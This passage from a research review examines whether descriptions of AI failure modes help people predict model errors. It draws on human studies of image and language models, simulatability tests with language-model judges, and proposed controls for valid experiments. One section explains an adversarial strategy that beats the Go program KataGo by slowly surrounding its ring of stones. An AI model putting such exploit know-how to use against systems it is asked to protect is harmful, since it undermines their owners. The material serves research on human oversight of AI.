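*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses prototypes, example situations that stand for a type of action, such as turning left. It cites 2023 work by Kenny and others in which prototypes chosen by people helped users predict both an agent's successes and its failures. In the 2026 paper's own study, two groups of 25 people had to anticipate the decisions of an agent in a car-racing game under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. One group saw prototypes and the other saw no explanation,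 so the study can't show whether prototypes work better than a description in words.

### A weakness that a Go player could exploit

The clearest case of a description that lets someone predict a failure comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was otherwise a weak player.

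Go players can describe the weakness in their own terms. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. If KataGo's stones form a large ring around some of the opponent's, and the opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy from the program's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

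He could tell from the board when the condition was nearly met, predict that the program would not defend itself, and steer new games towards that position. Nobody had to build a concept detector, because Go players already recognise groups, rings and captures at a glance.

The example is limited evidence about descriptions. It involves one expert, who helped with the research and studied games as well as the description, and there was no comparison group without the description. The description also came only after a long automated search had found the weakness. Because the expert was trying to cause the failure, his wins don't show how well he could have predicted losses in games he only watched.

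## Whether descriptions help people anticipate image and language models

Studies with robots and cars are small because each failure takes time to stage. A photograph or an exam question takes seconds to judge, so researchers have tested descriptions of image and language models on more people and more cases, and recently on language models that stand in for people. Most of the human studies measure whether people answer more accurately with a model's help, not whether they can anticipate its errors.

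### Telling people where a model errs

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave each of 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw a model's answers, and a third saw both the answers and descriptions of where the model errs.

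The researchers scripted the answers instead of using a real model, and told people that the model was 90% accurate. Each person judged 30 items. The scripted answers were right for 19 of 20 ordinary items but only two of five items in one weak group and one of five in another.

| Task | Weak group, 40% accurate | Weak group, 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
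| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Two species of wren | Two species of woodpecker |

The description appeared next to each item in a weak group and gave the model's accuracy on items of that type. People therefore didn't have to remember the description or recognise when it applied, which an overseer would have to do.

People who saw the descriptions were more accurate than people who worked alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups on satellite images, where people working alone already got about 90% right. But people who saw the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who saw only the model's answers, so those answers may account for much of the gain.

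The woodpecker results are the best evidence that the descriptions help. People who saw only the model's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the description did no worse than those working alone.

The descriptions also seemed to make people rely on the model more for ordinary items. On ordinary reviews, people gained roughly 14 points over working alone when they saw the model's answers, and roughly 20 when they also saw the descriptions, although the study doesn't report this difference as significant. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that confining the errors to a few known groups makes the model look more dependable outside them. This helped here because the model was 95% accurate outside those groups. If the vocabulary lacked words for another failure mode, the same effect could lead people to accept errors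 that no description warned them about.

On reviews, the descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy in either weak group. A review is either genuine or fake, so always choosing the opposite of the model's answer would have scored 60% in one group and 80% in the other. People apparently did not realize this, and the researchers suspect that the descriptions did not explain clearly enough what to do. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not differ significantly between people who saw the descriptions and people who saw only the answers.

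### Teaching people when to rely on a model

Real models don't come with a list of the groups they do badly on. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) follows an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which asked people to write the descriptions themselves. Only half described the regions correctly, and they went on to perform significantly better than the rest. Johnson and colleagues similarly found that people often misdescribe a model's weaknesses after looking at grouped errors. The 2023 method, IntegrAI, therefore writes the descriptions automatically and then teaches them to people.

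1. **Record how people use the model.** One round of data shows how people answer alone, and another shows when they accept the model's answer.
2. **Find regions where they should change their behaviour.** IntegrAI turns each example into an embedding *e* that also includes the model's answer. A region has a centre *c*, a radius γ and weights *w* that stretch or shrink each dimension, and it contains every example for which ‖*w* ∘ (*e* − *c*)‖ < γ. Each region comes with one piece of advice, to use the model's answer or to ignore it.
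3. **Describe each region.** A language model sees 15 examples from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a description. The system then finds the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst, adds both, and asks for a new description.
4. **Teach the regions.** People judge an example from each region, learn whether they and the model were right, and then see the description, the advice and more examples. They repeat the lessons they got wrong.

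The search in step 2 looks for regions where following the advice would prevent the most errors. The gain for a region *N* is

G(*N*) = Σ_{*i* ∈ *N*} [ℓ(*y*ᵢ, usual decision) − ℓ(*y*ᵢ, advised decision)],

where *y*ᵢ is the correct answer and ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose a region contains 100 night-time images. If people make 30 errors by deciding as usual and would make 18 by always using the model's answer, the gain is 12. A region can therefore be worth teaching even if the model errs there fairly often, provided that people err more.

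The outside examples in step 3 are meant to stop descriptions from becoming too broad. For a group of photographs that all contained apples, the language model wrote "fruit" without outside examples and "apple" with them. On average, though, the improvement was small, with the similarity between the description and the right word rising from 65 to 68 out of 100 after ten rounds of refinement. Each figure had a standard error of about 3.

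Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with help from an object detector. In the other, they used GPT-3.5 to help answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
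| People with the model, no training | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the model, after IntegrAI's training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After the training, with advice also shown during the task | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Advice shown during the task, no training | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Practice on examples from Domino's regions, no descriptions | 80.4% | not tested |

The training raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042), although the paper's introduction reports a gain of 5.2%. It had no measurable effect on the exam questions. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already contained clues to many of its errors, such as statements that a question lacked information. They also cite the wide gap in accuracy between people and the model.

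The traffic-light result doesn't show that the descriptions caused the gain. The group in the last row practised and received feedback but saw no descriptions, and it finished only 2.2 points behind the trained group. Each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups also practised on different regions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

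Even the untrained group received a card listing the detector's accuracy in several kinds of scene. One entry listed 62% accuracy for images with one to four traffic lights. Nobody can use that entry as a warning, because anyone who knows an image contains one to four traffic lights has already solved the task. A useful failure description needs a condition that the reader can check without knowing the answer.

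### Why teaching failed on exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues may have gotten their result on exam questions because GPT-3.5's errors followed no pattern worth teaching, because IntegrAI described the patterns badly, or because people learned the patterns but the study measured the wrong thing. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined each explanation in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

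To find out whether patterns exist, they grouped questions by labels that people had already assigned, such as the exam subject. For each group, they measured coverage, which is the share of all errors that fall in the group, or recall. They also measured the error ratio, *r*, which is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. The precision of the group's label as a failure description is *r*/(1 + *r*), so their threshold of 0.5 for *r* means that the model gets at least a third of the group's questions wrong. "Snow", with 100 errors and 900 successes in the earlier example, has a ratio of 0.11 and would not qualify.

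| Model and questions | Groups that qualify | Share of all errors covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS school mathematics | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS school mathematics | 1 | 11.2% |

Patterns do exist, but the first row is of limited help because all five mathematics subjects qualify, so the labels amount to a warning against using GPT-3.5 for any of these questions. With the more capable GPT-4o, the only group that qualifies leaves almost 90% of the errors unexplained. Both models are old, and newer ones that make fewer mistakes on such questions would probably leave even fewer groups to teach people about.

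Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could recover these known patterns. A language model compared each known pattern with the closest generated description and scored the match from 1 to 5. The researchers found that descriptions that scored 4 were generally detailed enough, while those that scored 3 often left out something important. For example, when the pattern was division and multiplication of fractions, a description that mentioned both operations on fractions and whole numbers scored 4, and one about word problems with "sequential operations on fractions" scored 3.

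The simplest method gave GPT-4o all of a model's wrong answers and asked what they had in common. Its scores average about 3.6 over seven combinations of model and question set, compared with 2.9 for IntegrAI. Poor descriptions may therefore have contributed to the earlier failure. But this score measures only whether a method finds the known patterns, not whether it produces false ones. The simple method doesn't use the model's correct answers, so its descriptions may be as imprecise as "snow".

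### What people learned from the descriptions

To test the third explanation, Stringham and colleagues repeated the teaching with IntegrAI's original questions and descriptions but changed the measure. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, decided whether to use the model for each of 20 exam questions or answered that they were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions and judged the same questions again.

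Scores improved for 18 of the 20 people (p = 0.0009). The average gain was 20 percentage points for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 for those with one. Teaching can therefore appear to work when researchers measure anticipation, even though the 2023 study found no benefit to team accuracy. The two results come from different people, so nobody has shown that the same person can get better at anticipating errors without answering more accurately.

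There was also no control group, and people saw the same questions twice, so some might have improved without the descriptions. The scoring appears to have rewarded answers that followed the taught rules, whether or not the model was wrong. Five questions matched no description, and "uncertain" was apparently the right response to them. Accuracy on these rose from 0% to 63%. If they made up a quarter of each person's questions, they alone would have raised the average score by 16 points, about as much as the whole improvement.

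The results by subject show where people struggled to apply the descriptions.

| Subject | Accuracy before teaching | Accuracy after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named the first two subjects but not the last three. One said the model does well on questions related to sociology, and people may have taken this to include moral scenarios. They expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral scenarios questions before the teaching and on only three afterwards. A vague description can make people worse at anticipating errors just outside the cases it was meant for.

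### Anticipating an error without being able to correct it

Stringham and colleagues argue that team accuracy can hide successful teaching, because someone may know that the model is probably wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose a model answers 73 of 100 exam questions correctly, but only 8 of the 20 that require a calculation. A person learns this description, ignores the model on the 20 calculations and accepts its other 80 answers.

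| Person's own accuracy on calculations | Calculations right | Other questions right | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing among four options) | 5 | 65 | 70% |
| 40% (as good as the model) | 8 | 65 | 73% |
| 80% | 16 | 65 | 81% |

All three people anticipate the model's errors equally well, with a precision of 60% because the model is wrong on 12 of the 20 calculations. Only the third gets more questions right than someone who always accepts the model's answer. If *n* questions match the description, and the person and the model have accuracies *h* and *m* on them, ignoring the model changes the number of correct answers by

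*n*(*h* − *m*).

On the real exam questions, people alone were about 20 points less accurate than GPT-3.5, so they may have been able to do better than the model on only a few topics. If so, even a perfect description of its errors might have had little effect on team accuracy.

The example assumes that the person must choose an answer. An overseer can often stop the agent, ask an expert or run a test instead. The description would help the first person in the table if they could pass the 20 calculations to someone else. A study that measures only team accuracy would miss this benefit.

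### Concepts that people can correct

People can also correct a wrong concept score in a concept bottleneck model. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 people with dermatology expertise and 104 non-professional Blackjack players.

Each of the twelve dermatology participants diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right on seven of the images. All of them could see and change the model's concept scores. The seven who changed scores averaged 78.6% accuracy, and the five who didn't averaged 78.0%. With so few participants, the study could not have detected even a fairly large effect.

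The Blackjack players tried to choose the best move according to a standard strategy guide. The model's concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Some players had a model that was 98.9% accurate, and others had one that was 81.3% accurate because the aces and sevens it had learned from were in a different style.

| Average accuracy of the players' moves | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
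|---|---|---|
| Model's suggestion only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggestion and concept scores | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could change the scores but didn't | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Changed the scores | 83.8% | 84.3% |

The table leaves out the groups that also saw saliency maps. Showing the concept scores improved accuracy (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test), but changing them did not make a significant difference. The players in the last two rows chose whether to change anything, so those rows don't show the effect of making a change.

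Players were good at noticing wrong concepts. Like the driver watching CW-Net's display, they could compare each concept with what was in front of them. Players generally made fewer changes as they got used to the models, but when a Blackjack model misread the cards, they kept making about two per move. Their changes often made the scores more accurate.

Better concept scores mostly did not improve the model's decisions, except with the less accurate Blackjack model. Koh and colleagues had found large gains on X-rays when they inserted correct values, but people change only the few concepts that seem important to them. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on different concepts than people do. Someone can therefore correctly identify a concept the model misread and still be wrong about whether it caused the error.

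The researchers used agreement with the model as a sign of trust. The dermatology participants agreed with it on 82% of images when they made no changes, which the researchers considered over-trust because the model was only 70% accurate. Like the trust ratings in the robot study, this figure doesn't show whether people trusted the model in the right cases, and the researchers never asked them to predict its next mistake.

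### Language models as substitute readers

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps a reader predict what a model will do. The usual measure is

Δ = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models in their place. This makes large comparisons possible, but the results are useful to an overseer only if the models respond to explanations as people do.

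Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two kinds of reader in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* A language model answered a yes-or-no question and explained its answer. The reader then predicted the model's answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. For example, the first question might be whether all birds can fly, and the second whether some birds can.

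| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 28 people | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Their confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Share of cases where a model judge agreed with the people | 60.1% | 59.1% |

The gain in accuracy was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance, but people became much more confident. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the second question, but they could also mislead. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant incorrectly inferred that the model would consider police officers' work dangerous.

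Model judges appeared to benefit much more than people did. On average, explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. These averages cover explanations from three models, whereas people saw only GPT-4's, so the comparison isn't exact. The judges may also have improved partly because explanations made them more willing to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored 40.5% on one set of questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that declining to predict counted as an error.

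The model judge agreed with people on only about 60% of the cases that both judged, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A large gain for a model judge is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a human overseer.

### Predicting the answer without using the explanation

A simulator used in place of a human reader can often predict a model's answer by answering the question itself, so a worthless explanation may not lower its score. If a model is right 95% of the time, a simulator that answers every question correctly will predict 95% of the model's answers and none of its failures.

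*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports strong signs of this shortcut. Language models with up to about 15 billion parameters had to predict the output of text classifiers, such as the profession a classifier would assign to a biography. The classifier had mislabelled half the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

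On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the class names. This required matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its outputs. They probably managed it because they and the classifier confused the same texts. Explanations added little for three of the four simulators, and the fourth tended to do worse with them.

The content of the explanation often made little difference. In one test with the classes "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon", a poor method associated "dentist" with words such as "scholarship" and "professor", and a better one associated it with "dentistry" and "teeth". Simulators averaged 71.2% with either explanation. Telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. The clearest gains came on texts about easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where simply answering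 the question was harder.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" is meant to stop the simulator from answering without learning something from the examples or explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with an empty explanation whose only concept was the name of the predicted class. If the classifier called someone a surgeon, the explanation was "surgeon". The simulator could learn from this what "Class 1" means, but not how the classifier decides or when it errs. The empty explanation still scored higher than every genuine concept explanation.

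These results show that a simulator can score highly without learning anything specific about the classifier. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove simulators ignore explanations. Larger models may also behave differently.

A second paper, Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), measures how much of the gain is specific to the model being explained. A judge read a passage, one model's answer to a question about it and the reasoning behind that answer. It then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Reasoning from a Llama model raised the judge's accuracy at predicting that model's exact answers by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy for two other models by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the gain seems to come from information about the passage or the task that would help predict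 any of the models' answers.

### Controls for a valid test

A test of failure descriptions needs a control for each of these ways of scoring well. Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the model's errors, adding an explanation that only leaks the label, using several simulators, and choosing tasks that the simulators cannot easily solve from prior knowledge. The weaknesses of the human studies suggest several more controls.

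| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A group that practises on the same examples without descriptions | Gains from practice and feedback |
| New cases, with both failures and successes | Remembering earlier questions or always expecting failure |
| Scoring against what the model actually does | Credit for repeating a wrong rule |
| Descriptions written for a different model | Gains from general information about the task |
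| A description that only reveals the answer | Gains from leaked labels |
| No sign of which cases match the description | Having someone else recognise the condition |
| Separate questions about the model's error and the right answer | Mistaking an inability to correct errors for an inability to anticipate them |
| People and substitute readers judging the same cases | Results that hold only for language models |

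Adding failures to a test makes it more informative but also inflates precision, which drops when failures are rarer, as it did with the robot alarms. If readers expect failure in 70% of the cases where the model fails and 20% of those where it succeeds, their precision is 78% when half the cases are failures but 16% when 5% are. A study should therefore report how often readers expect failure both when the model fails and when it succeeds.

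The test also needs enough people to detect an improvement. Suppose each person predicts the outcome of 40 cases and gets about 60% right. Detecting an improvement of 5 percentage points with 80% probability would take at least 38 people in each group, even if everyone were equally skilled. Detecting an improvement of 2 points, like the one in Hong and Roth's human study, would take about 235 per group.
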